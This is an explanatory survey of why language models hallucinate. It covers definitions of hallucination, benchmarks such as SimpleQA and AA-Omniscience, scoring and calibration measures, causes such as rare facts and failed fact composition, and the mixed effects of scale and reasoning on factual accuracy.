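# Knowledge, reasoning and reliability in AI systems, and whether hallucinations can be eliminated

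## What hallucination, knowledge, reasoning and reliability mean

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states as if it were true. Typical examples are an invented date, a book that nobody wrote or a made-up expansion of an acronym. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that three newer assistants all gave wrong answers when asked what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard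 Group Buy".

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) distinguishes hallucination in language models from the medical term, which means a sensory experience without an external stimulus. A language model hallucinates when it produces false content in reply to a question, often with no sign that the content is made up. The lack of a sign causes most of the practical trouble, because readers can't tell a false birthday from a true one just by reading the answer.

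### The stages of training

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to texts. Given the beginning of a text, it computes how likely each possible next word is (strictly, each possible next token, which may be part of a word). It writes sentences and whole documents by repeatedly picking a word, adding it to the text and computing again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion of them.

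In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a large body of text and adjust its parameters so that the words that come next receive higher probability. Grammar and spelling help with this task, and so do facts. A model that gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" predicts better than one that does not. Pretraining therefore leaves a great deal of factual knowledge in the parameters, but it does not label any sentence as true or false. The resulting base model continues text as such text usually continues. A sentence that begins "He was born on" usually continues with a date, so the model tends to produce one whether or not the training text ever gave the right date.

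Post-training covers the later stages of training, which turn the base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on example conversations. They also have people or other models compare its responses, then adjust its parameters to make the preferred responses more likely. The best-known method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training methods reduce hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, though some hallucinations remain.

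A reasoning model has gone through a further kind of post-training, mostly reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, and then gives an answer. When the answer is right, training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to it. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer, so a false step on the way to a correct answer does not lower the reward.

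### Errors, lies and copied mistakes

Hallucinations are plausible errors that a model states without expressing doubt, which makes them harder to deal with than other errors. The greeting "Greatings. How kan eye help?", an example from Kalai and colleagues, contains errors but misleads nobody. A wrong answer labelled as a guess is also an error, but the reader can discount it.

Lying means saying something other than what you believe in order to deceive, whereas a hallucination requires neither the belief nor the intention. The simpler explanation for the three birthdays is that DeepSeek-V3 had no correct date to conceal and generated dates anyway, although the answers do not strictly prove this. Some researchers use the narrower word "confabulation" for such cases. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* applies it to answers that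 a model gives without enough knowledge to support them, and that turn out arbitrary or incompatible when the question is repeated. A false answer alone is not enough to determine whether models can lie.

Mistakes copied from the training text are harder to classify, because researchers disagree about whether they count as hallucinations. Large bodies of text contain many factual errors, and models reproduce some of them. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) would not count these as hallucinations. It defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text it has been given, whether or not the output is true. It gives the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023 and which, when later asked about the most recent Summer Olympics, names Tokyo rather than Paris. The answer is out of date, but it is consistent with the information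 the model had.

Drawing the line there is useful because the remedies differ. Abstention (declining to answer) prevents unsupported inventions, while an outdated or miscopied fact calls for better data or for looking the answer up. But outsiders can seldom inspect the training data, so the definition of hallucination as a plausible falsehood is easier to apply. It also fits the needs of people who rely on an answer, since they care whether it is true. Under that definition, a copied mistake stated as fact is still a hallucination, but one with a known cause in the data. The two definitions coincide in the idealised case that Kalai and colleagues analyse mathematically, where every training text is true, because a false statement then can't have any support in the data.

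### Contradicting the prompt and contradicting the world

A model can also make mistakes about the text in its prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is 1, which can be worked out from the question alone. In ten independent trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and two other assistants did no better, with answers as high as 6 and 7. Researchers call an error that contradicts the prompt an intrinsic hallucination. In a more consequential example from Cossio, a model summarizes an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and writes that the agency rejected it.

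The false birthday is an extrinsic hallucination. Nothing in the prompt contradicts it, and only a source outside the conversation can show that it is false. This makes extrinsic hallucinations take more work to catch. A reader can check a summary against the article, but has to find a record of a birthday to check it, and for an obscure person there may be hardly any.

In an example from Bang and colleagues, a document falsely states that the 2024 Olympics took place in Cape Town. A user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers "Paris". Bang and colleagues count this as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though Paris was the host. The answer is also a hallucination under the plausible-falsehood definition if it is read as a claim about the document, which is what the user asked for.

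### Knowing, working out, and knowing whether one knows

Stored knowledge, which researchers often call parametric knowledge, is the facts a model can produce from its own parameters without looking anything up. To measure it, researchers have to switch off search and ask about facts that were probably in the model's training data. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for example, uses only questions whose answers Wikipedia explicitly supports, because a model's pretraining data very likely included Wikipedia. If the model misses a question, the cause is therefore more likely to be a failure of recall than a gap in the training data.

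Reasoning, by contrast, derives or checks something that the model has not stored, such as the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word as a few tokens, something like D/EEP/SEE/K, so it cannot read the count directly from its input. Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counts letters reliably. Its chain of thought spells out the word, goes through the letters one at a time and finds one D. A date of birth, however, cannot be derived from a name, so longer reasoning does not help a model that has neither stored the date nor found it in a document.

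The remaining ability is to tell whether an answer is likely to be right before giving it. A model needs this most when there is nothing to recall. Bang and colleagues include a test with questions about things that do not exist. In their example, a model describes a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse as known for its collection of novels. The model should decline to answer, but knowing more facts about real bookstores does not guarantee that it will.

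A single question can require all three abilities. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) includes one that asks for the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry, which is 30 years. Without a search engine, a model must have both birth years stored and subtract them correctly. If it has only one of the years, it also has to detect that the other is missing. Otherwise it will fill in a plausible year, subtract correctly and report a wrong number in the same tone as a right one. The correct arithmetic will make the answer look better founded than it is.

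A system is reliable, in the sense that matters to a user, if the user can act on its answers. This depends on its knowledge, its reasoning and its ability to recognize what it does not know. A system that stores many facts but cannot recognize its limits fills the gaps with inventions. One that reasons well from a false premise reaches a false conclusion. One that detects its own ignorance perfectly but has stored very little rarely misleads anyone, but it is also rarely useful.

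### Two tests of factual recall

Much of the evidence on hallucination comes from collections of short questions with known answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the most widely used one, OpenAI's SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions. A human trainer wrote each question and its answer, with a link to a supporting page, and a second trainer answered it independently. The question was kept only if the two agreed. Each question had to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. To ensure the questions were hard, at least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models had to be wrong. A third trainer answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and from the disagreements Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

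A language model compares each response with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged. For example, the correct answer to a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too counts as incorrect.

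Haas and colleagues at Google later found more problems in the set than that estimate suggests. It contained wrong reference answers and many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities. They cut it to 1,000 questions and gave the numerical answers explicit margins of error. Models score almost perfectly on this version with search switched on, so their scores without search measure what they have stored.

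*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a newer test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences and mathematics. A program built on GPT-5 writes the questions from authoritative sources, then revises or discards those that are ambiguous, too easy or dependent on one text. For instance, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The model being tested is instructed that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. Another model grades the answers and can mark them partly correct, as when the answer is "25" and the reference answer is 24.8.

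Both tests consist of questions chosen because models find them difficult, so a high rate of wrong answers on them is not the rate a person would see in everyday use.

### The measures, on one example

Suppose two models are asked the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. Model B gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 50. Here *c* is the number of correct answers, *w* the number of wrong answers, *a* the number of abstentions and *N* the total number of questions.

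| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* / *N* | 60% | 45% |
| Coverage | (*c* + *w*) / *N* | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy among attempted answers | *c* / (*c* + *w*) | 67% | 90% |
| Hallucination rate | *w* / (*w* + *a*) | 75% | 9% |
| Net score | 100 × (*c* − *w*) / *N* | 30 | 40 |

Model A does better on accuracy and coverage, and model B does better on all the other measures. Of these measures, AA-Omniscience uses accuracy, the hallucination rate and the net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index. It includes partly correct answers in the denominators, but in the net score they count neither for nor against the model. SimpleQA's measures include accuracy among attempted answers, which it calls "correct given attempted".

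The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one. Model A's rate is 75% because, of the 40 questions it failed to get right, it answered 30 falsely and abstained on 10. A third of all the answers it gave were false, not three quarters. The rate can look absurd in isolation, since a model with 99 right answers, one wrong answer and no abstentions has a hallucination rate of 100%. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues instead use the term to mean the share of all questions answered wrongly, which would be 30% for A and 5% for B.

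Which of the two models is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. Wei and colleagues describe the general version, in which a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. Model A then scores 60 − 30*L* and model B scores 45 − 5*L*, so B is ahead when *L* exceeds 0.6. At *L* = 3, A scores −30 and B scores +30. At *L* = 9, B scores 0, because a model needs to be right on 90% of its attempts to break even at that penalty, and B is right on exactly 90%.

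The penalty *L* also determines when answering makes sense. If the chance of being right is *q*, answering gains *q* and loses (1 − *q*)*L* on average, so it beats abstaining when *q* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). That threshold is 50% for the net score and zero for plain accuracy, under which any guess is worth making. No single penalty suits every use, since some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues remark that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator.

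The net score can also mislead, because a model that abstains on every question scores 0. As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, that score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original AA-Omniscience results. None of the models came close to abstaining on everything, but the possibility is a reason to look at coverage as well.

SimpleQA's usual summary figure is the F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy among attempted answers. It equals 2*c* / (*N* + *c* + *w*), which is 63% for model A and 60% for model B. A leads again because an extra guess raises the F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. Model A would gain from guesses that are only 32% likely to be correct. Wei and colleagues knew that the F-score could still reward guessing and proposed the penalty to fix this.

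Real models show the same contrast as A and B. Haas and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 97% of the questions and got 34% of the whole set right, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted 36% and got 19% right. GPT-4o had the higher F-score, 34.9 to 28.3. But the same figures imply a net score of about −28 for GPT-4o and +3 for Claude Opus 4, and hallucination rates of 95% and 20%. Newer models have since replaced both, but the choice of measure can reverse a ranking of their successors just as easily.

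### Two senses of calibration

Calibration is a term that researchers use for two different properties, and confusing them makes parts of the literature look contradictory.

Confidence calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are correct. Wei and colleagues tested this by asking models for their best guess and a percentage confidence, and found that models from 2024 consistently overstated their confidence. They also asked each question 100 times and compared how often a model gave its most common answer with how often that answer was right. Kalai and colleagues also observed overconfidence in four frontier models from 2025, which answered too often even when the question stated a heavy penalty for errors.

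Distributional calibration is a weaker property, and it concerns the probabilities that a model assigns to texts rather than anything it states about its own certainty. Let *p* be the distribution of the training text and *p̂* the model's own distribution. Collect all the texts to which the model gives more than some fixed probability, and call that collection *T*. The model is calibrated in this sense if *T* has the same total probability under both distributions, that is, if

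δ = |*p̂*(*T*) − *p*(*T*)|

is close to zero. One can estimate δ by drawing samples from the training text and from the model, and comparing how many of each fall in *T*. The requirement is so mild that a model which gives every plausible text the same probability meets it without having learned anything.

Kalai and colleagues compare distributional and confidence calibration with two standards for a weather forecaster. Distributional calibration is like a lenient standard, which requires only that the average forecast chance of rain match the share of days on which it rains, perhaps counting only days when the forecast exceeds some threshold. Confidence calibration is like a strict standard, which requires that it rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and so on for every value.

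A model can be calibrated in the distributional sense without reporting its confidence accurately, and vice versa. A base model may closely match the statistics of its training text but still answer "99%" when asked how sure it is, because people write that sort of thing. An assistant that declines whenever it lacks an answer, and otherwise reports its confidence accurately, no longer matches the training text, which contains far fewer refusals. The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues is using the distributional sense when it states that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", and is not recommending overconfidence. Distributional calibration matters because the statistical argument about pretraining relies on it.

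### Three open questions

These distinctions don't explain why a model that has stored so many facts still states falsehoods when it could decline to answer, or what it would need besides more facts.

The literature is divided on whether hallucinations can be eliminated. Cossio argues, based on a formal proof, that they are inevitable for any computable language model. OpenAI argues in the web article *Why language models hallucinate* that they are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

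A chain of thought might reveal a mistake that people would miss if they saw only the answer. But the model also generates the chain of thought, which can contain plausible falsehoods, so it does not always give people good grounds to trust the answer.

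## Why broad knowledge alone leaves a system unreliable

In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, textbooks and encyclopedias. The training text contained more science than any person could read in a lifetime, but users showed that Galactica invented papers, some under the names of real researchers, and wrote convincing scientific text that contained false claims. Meta withdrew the public version after three days.

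Later models have stored far more knowledge, but broad knowledge still doesn't guarantee reliability. On AA-Omniscience in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but also hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%. General ability was also a poor guide to reliability. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, had a better net score than several newer models that beat it on most other tests.

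Several mechanisms produce this gap. Reasoning repairs some of them almost completely and others hardly at all.

### Rare facts

How well a model recalls a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appears in its training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, using models whose training text was public. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of which city Dante was born in. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten such documents, and more than 55% of those with around 10,000.

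Two checks count against the explanation that questions about rare facts are simply harder. People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had lost many documents but changed little on those that had lost only a few, which the original model could seldom answer anyway. The document counts are rough, since only a third of the 300 documents checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

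A more recent study, *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026), tested 38 models on the task that Galactica handled badly. It asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and an automated service checked the references against library databases. Each answer received a score between 0 and 1 for being real and relevant. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million scholarly works, and 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas, which has 32.

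For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, Smith and colleagues fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The number of works stands in for how often the topic comes up in training text that outsiders can't inspect. The fit gives α = 1.48 and β = 0.46, which implies that a tenfold increase in parameters makes up for a topic having roughly 1,600 times less literature.

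The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation, and the study is correlational. Smith co-founded the checking service, so the other four authors ran the comparison with human raters. In that comparison, the service never marked a fabricated reference as real.

Smith and colleagues explain the formula with an account of how models store facts. A model has to store more facts than it has separate dimensions, so the facts overlap. When the model retrieves one fact, the others interfere, typically by an amount proportional to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of dimensions. Repetition in the training text strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger model has less interference. The model recalls the fact when the signal exceeds the interference. The data fit this account, though other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

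When the signal is too weak, the model still produces an answer but falls back on common material. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B produced an author called Smith on all 24 topics.

A model can fail to recall facts that are stored in its parameters. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026). They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts but, without reasoning, could not recall 26–34% of them.

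Rarity reduced recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages in the sample and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% from the popular pages and 63.3% from the unpopular ones. These results probably understate how many facts the model hasn't stored, because even an obscure Wikipedia page is more prominent than, say, a local obituary.

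In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues had classed as stored but not known, compared with at most 20% of those the models had not stored. A model can write down related material as it reasons, which may then cue the missing name much as the original passage does. If the model never stored the name, any name it writes is a guess.

### Facts that do not combine

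A model can also have two facts and fail to combine them. Suppose it has stored that the painter George Frederic Watts's first wife was Ellen Terry, and that Terry was born in Coventry. If a user asks where Watts's first wife was born, the model can answer "Coventry" straight away only if it identifies Terry and then looks up her birthplace before it starts writing. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and Terry is the bridge entity.

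*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tests the ability to store facts separately from the ability to combine them. The researchers gave four models, including GPT-4o, further training on invented facts. All four then recalled the individual facts perfectly, but they did no better than chance when they had to immediately answer two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. With a chain of thought, they answered new questions with good accuracy.

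In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on a small model they trained from scratch on an artificial world of entities and relations. The training text stated every fact individually, but used only some of them in two-hop questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if their second fact had already been used in other two-hop questions. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, the model kept failing however long training continued.

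The cause was the order of processing. A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes text through a stack of layers. This one had eight, and it had identified the bridge entity by the fifth. But on single facts, the lower layers had already found the answer by that point, and the upper layers had learned only to turn it into an output word. In the Watts example, the link from Terry to Coventry would be stored in the lower layers, and the model would identify Terry too late to use it.

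Zhang and colleagues overcame this by running the text through the same layers twice, after which the model answered every type of two-hop question. But it is not settled whether this remedy works more generally. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models to predict every word of the text, as real language models do, instead of only the answers. On questions whose bridge entity had appeared in no two-hop training example, a standard transformer and two looped designs answered almost none correctly. Zhang and Chen's own looped design improved for a while and then got worse, even though it could still recall both facts.

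Models can fail even when the prompt contains all the facts, so storage is not the only problem. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt gives three people's birth years and three statements, each saying that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. Answering the question requires following one of these links, and guessing would be right a third of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens, were right about 50% of the time. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

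Real assistants do better than these controlled models, partly because training text often states common combinations of facts outright. Even so, *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that in up to 18% of cases models answered both parts of a two-hop question correctly but got the whole question wrong. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) argues that models can learn to combine facts without writing out the steps, but only with a great deal of training data.

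Writing out the steps is the easier fix. Once the model has written "Ellen Terry", the remaining question is simply where she was born. Reasoning works well here because both facts are already in the model. If either is missing, the reasoning fails at that step.

### Facts that work in only one direction

A related failure involves just one fact. A model may correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse after finding that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not answer "What is B?"

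The effect is weaker in recent models but has not gone away. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, without reasoning, recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the direction of the original text and 74% in the reverse direction. Their results also suggest that "curse" overstates the problem. When the models only had to choose the answer from a list, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for 9 of the 13 models they were easier. The models had stored the link and could recognize it in either direction, but they had trouble producing the answer to reverse questions unaided.

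With reasoning, the gap for GPT-5 shrank from 9 points to 2. In a chain of thought, the model can, for example, list some bands from Manchester, where the Boardwalk was, and recall where each first played. This turns a reverse question into a series of direct ones, but it works only if Oasis is on the list.

### Counting letters

DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in DEEPSEEK shows that a model can also lack a procedure. The model receives each of the word's tokens as an identifying number. The number for the token "SEE" doesn't show which letters the token contains, so the model has to learn each token's spelling from its training text.

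Storing more facts would be an awkward way to make a model count letters reliably. The model would need to store not just the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK, but the count of every letter in every word, misspelling and product name that a user might type. A procedure for spelling and counting covers all of them. A model that tries to recall the answer instead of counting produces a number that looks reasonable for that kind of question.

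Kalai and colleagues class this as a failure of the model rather than a lack of information, and they illustrate the distinction with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. In the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind," both "her" and "his" follow the words "out of", so a trigram model has to make the same prediction in both. If the two sentences are equally common and the model has to choose between "her" and "his", it is wrong at least half the time, no matter how much text it was trained on.

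Reasoning corrects the letter count, as it did for DeepSeek-R1, because the task requires no additional information from the outside world. Assuming that R1 and V3 had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues take R1's success as evidence that V3 was the wrong kind of model for the task. They add that the question's unfamiliarity may also have contributed to the error. The model must still spell the word correctly when it reasons, because it won't count a letter it skips.

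### Familiar wording

Kalai and colleagues also mention the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" They weigh the same, but many texts describe lead as heavy and feathers as light, and a model that follows this association will answer "lead". If the user instead asks about *two* pounds of feathers and a pound of lead, a model that has stored the usual riddle may wrongly reply that they weigh the same.

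Kalai and colleagues give the question as an illustration and don't report testing it. The evidence for a general effect is indirect. Smith and colleagues cite research on "knowledge overshadowing", in which common knowledge suppresses the recall of related but rarer facts. However, Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions, and found no significant difference. Simple rephrasing therefore seems to do little harm. A question is probably riskier when it closely resembles another one with a different and much more common answer.

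Reasoning should help a model compare the feathers and the lead, since the prompt states both weights. A model that writes "feathers: 2 pounds; lead: 1 pound" in its chain of thought then only needs to compare two numbers. But if it first mistakes the question for the old riddle about equal weights, its later steps build on that mistake.

### Mistakes that grow

Because a model continues its own text, an early mistake becomes part of the input for everything it writes next. Suppose a user asks whether 7,919 is prime and the model begins its answer with "No". A factorization usually follows such an answer, so the model may write that 7,919 = 11 × 719, even though 11 × 719 is 7,909 and 7,919 is prime.

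Language models sometimes give a wrong answer and then make further false claims to justify it, which researchers call snowballing. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Muru Zhang and others, 2023) tested this with questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often did so. When shown the false claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 recognized 87%. The models could therefore have rejected most of these claims, but they made them anyway to fit an answer they had already given. Both models are now old, but later ones still write their text in sequence.

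This mechanism helps explain why long answers are risky. Galactica wrote whole encyclopedia articles on request, and any detail it invented in the opening lines could shape the paragraphs that followed.

Reasoning first removes the simplest version of the problem, because the model can try some divisors before it answers "yes" or "no". But the model also continues from its own chain of thought, so later steps and the conclusion can rest on an early false statement unless one of those steps tests it. Asking the model about the claim again without the surrounding text, as in the 2023 experiment, avoids the pressure to stay consistent with that text.

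### Whether larger models solve the problem

One reply is that these failures are limited to small or early models and that scale will remove them. Considerable evidence supports this. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) describes asking successive models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o was right that the contest existed but gave made-up names for its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones from a single year, and by April 2026 several models could name challenges from several years. The developers do not disclose the models' sizes, so newer training text, rather than scale, may explain some of the improvement.

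Li also measured the effect of size directly, with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. At a fixed size, newer models were hardly more accurate than older ones, with a gain of 0.13 points a month that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Other researchers found that the model size needed for a given level of general ability halves every three and a half months. If factual recall had followed that trend, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Better training methods evidently let smaller models match the skills of larger ones, but do little to reduce the number of parameters needed to store arbitrary facts.

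Models must be very large to learn the rarest facts reliably. On Li's most obscure questions, the leading models scored only about 22–28%, and part of that was lucky guessing. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the score for rural school dropout prevention to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters, some 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has. Kandpal and colleagues had extrapolated from BLOOM to far larger models, with a quadrillion parameters according to their introduction and a quintillion according to their detailed analysis. These three parameter counts come from different tests and lie far outside the range of the data, so they are better evidence that a very large model would be needed than of how large it would have to be.

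Storing more facts also doesn't remove the other causes of error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts the models had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while a growing share of the errors involved facts the models had stored but could not recall. In the two-hop experiment with invented facts, GPT-4o also answered at chance level without a chain of thought, even though it was much larger than the other models tested.

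Another limit applies to facts with no pattern behind them. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) state a theorem about *m* unrelated yes-or-no facts. They claim that a model needs on the order of (*m*/ε²) log(*m*/δ) training examples to keep the error at or below ε with confidence 1 − δ.

For small ε this bound looks too high. If the examples contain no mistakes and every fact is equally likely to come up, about *m* ln(*m*/δ) examples are enough for each fact to appear at least once with probability 1 − δ, and a model that memorizes them will make no errors. Even with this correction, the model needs examples, and extra parameters cannot replace them. Even facts that appear only once cause errors, for statistical reasons that Kalai and colleagues analyse. A model of any size cannot learn a birthday that appears nowhere in its training text, so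 a system can only look it up or decline to answer.

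## What additional reasoning does to factual accuracy

Reasoning can help a model recover stored facts, but it also gives the model more opportunities to reach an unsupported answer. In April 2025 OpenAI published a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for o1, an earlier reasoning model.

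Both o1 and o3 reason before they answer, so this comparison can't show that reasoning makes models hallucinate, although many readers took it as evidence of that. o3 got more questions right than o1, 59% against 47%. If all these figures are shares of the whole test, o1 left 37% of the questions unanswered and o3 only 8%. This fits OpenAI's explanation that o3 makes more claims overall, both true and false. o4-mini got 36% right, which OpenAI attributed to smaller models having less world knowledge.

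A better test is to run the same model once with reasoning on and once with it off, so that the stored facts are the same in both runs.

### One model in two modes

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) did this with six models on 800 SimpleQA questions, without search. With reasoning on, the models wrote a few hundred tokens on average before answering. The table's first three measures are percentages of all questions. The last is the percentage of attempted answers that were correct, calculated from the others.

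| Model | Correct, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Declined, off → on | Correct among attempted, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 | 45 → 74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 | 15 → 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 | 30 → 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 | 38 → 36 |
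| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 | 5 → 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 | 8 → 9 |

With additional reasoning, GPT-5 answered more questions and still gave fewer wrong answers, so caution alone can't explain the improvement. Reasoning did not increase Qwen3-8B's factual knowledge, but it raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from a fifth to two thirds.

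With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, attempted many more questions. Its answers were about as likely to be right as before, so it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Reasoning raises Gemini's score only if the penalty *L* for a wrong answer is below about 0.5, whereas it raises GPT-5's score at any penalty.

The rows are not perfectly comparable because the models' instructions differed. Most models were told to answer only when sure. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were not, because with that instruction they declined over 80% of the questions. When Claude reasoned, it was told to use its whole allowance of thinking tokens, which may account for part of its result.

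Reasoning helped more on FRAMES, a test whose questions often require several facts (for example, "Which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died?"). GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%. Qwen3-8B, which had gained nothing on SimpleQA, rose from 8.3% to 17.0%. This fits the idea that writing out the steps lets a model combine facts that it can't combine otherwise.

Most SimpleQA questions ask for a single fact, so the gains there need another explanation. Calderon and colleagues offer one with their finding that reasoning recovers many facts that are stored but not readily recalled. According to the summary in Jung and Gonen (2026), *PHANTOMBENCH*, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to both cues from related material and the extra computation that more tokens allow.

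### When reasoning replaces a correct answer

Reasoning can raise a model's average accuracy while making some of its correct answers wrong. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3 models of five sizes on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and compared their answers to each question with and without reasoning. For the 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one on 11.74% of all questions and a right answer into a wrong one on 7.50%. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4%, but the model got wrong about one in seven of the questions it had answered correctly without reasoning.

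The same thing happened at every model size. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 10.22% of the questions and lost 6.27%. Some of these gains and losses are probably noise, because the models choose their words with some randomness, so two runs in the same mode would also differ on some questions.

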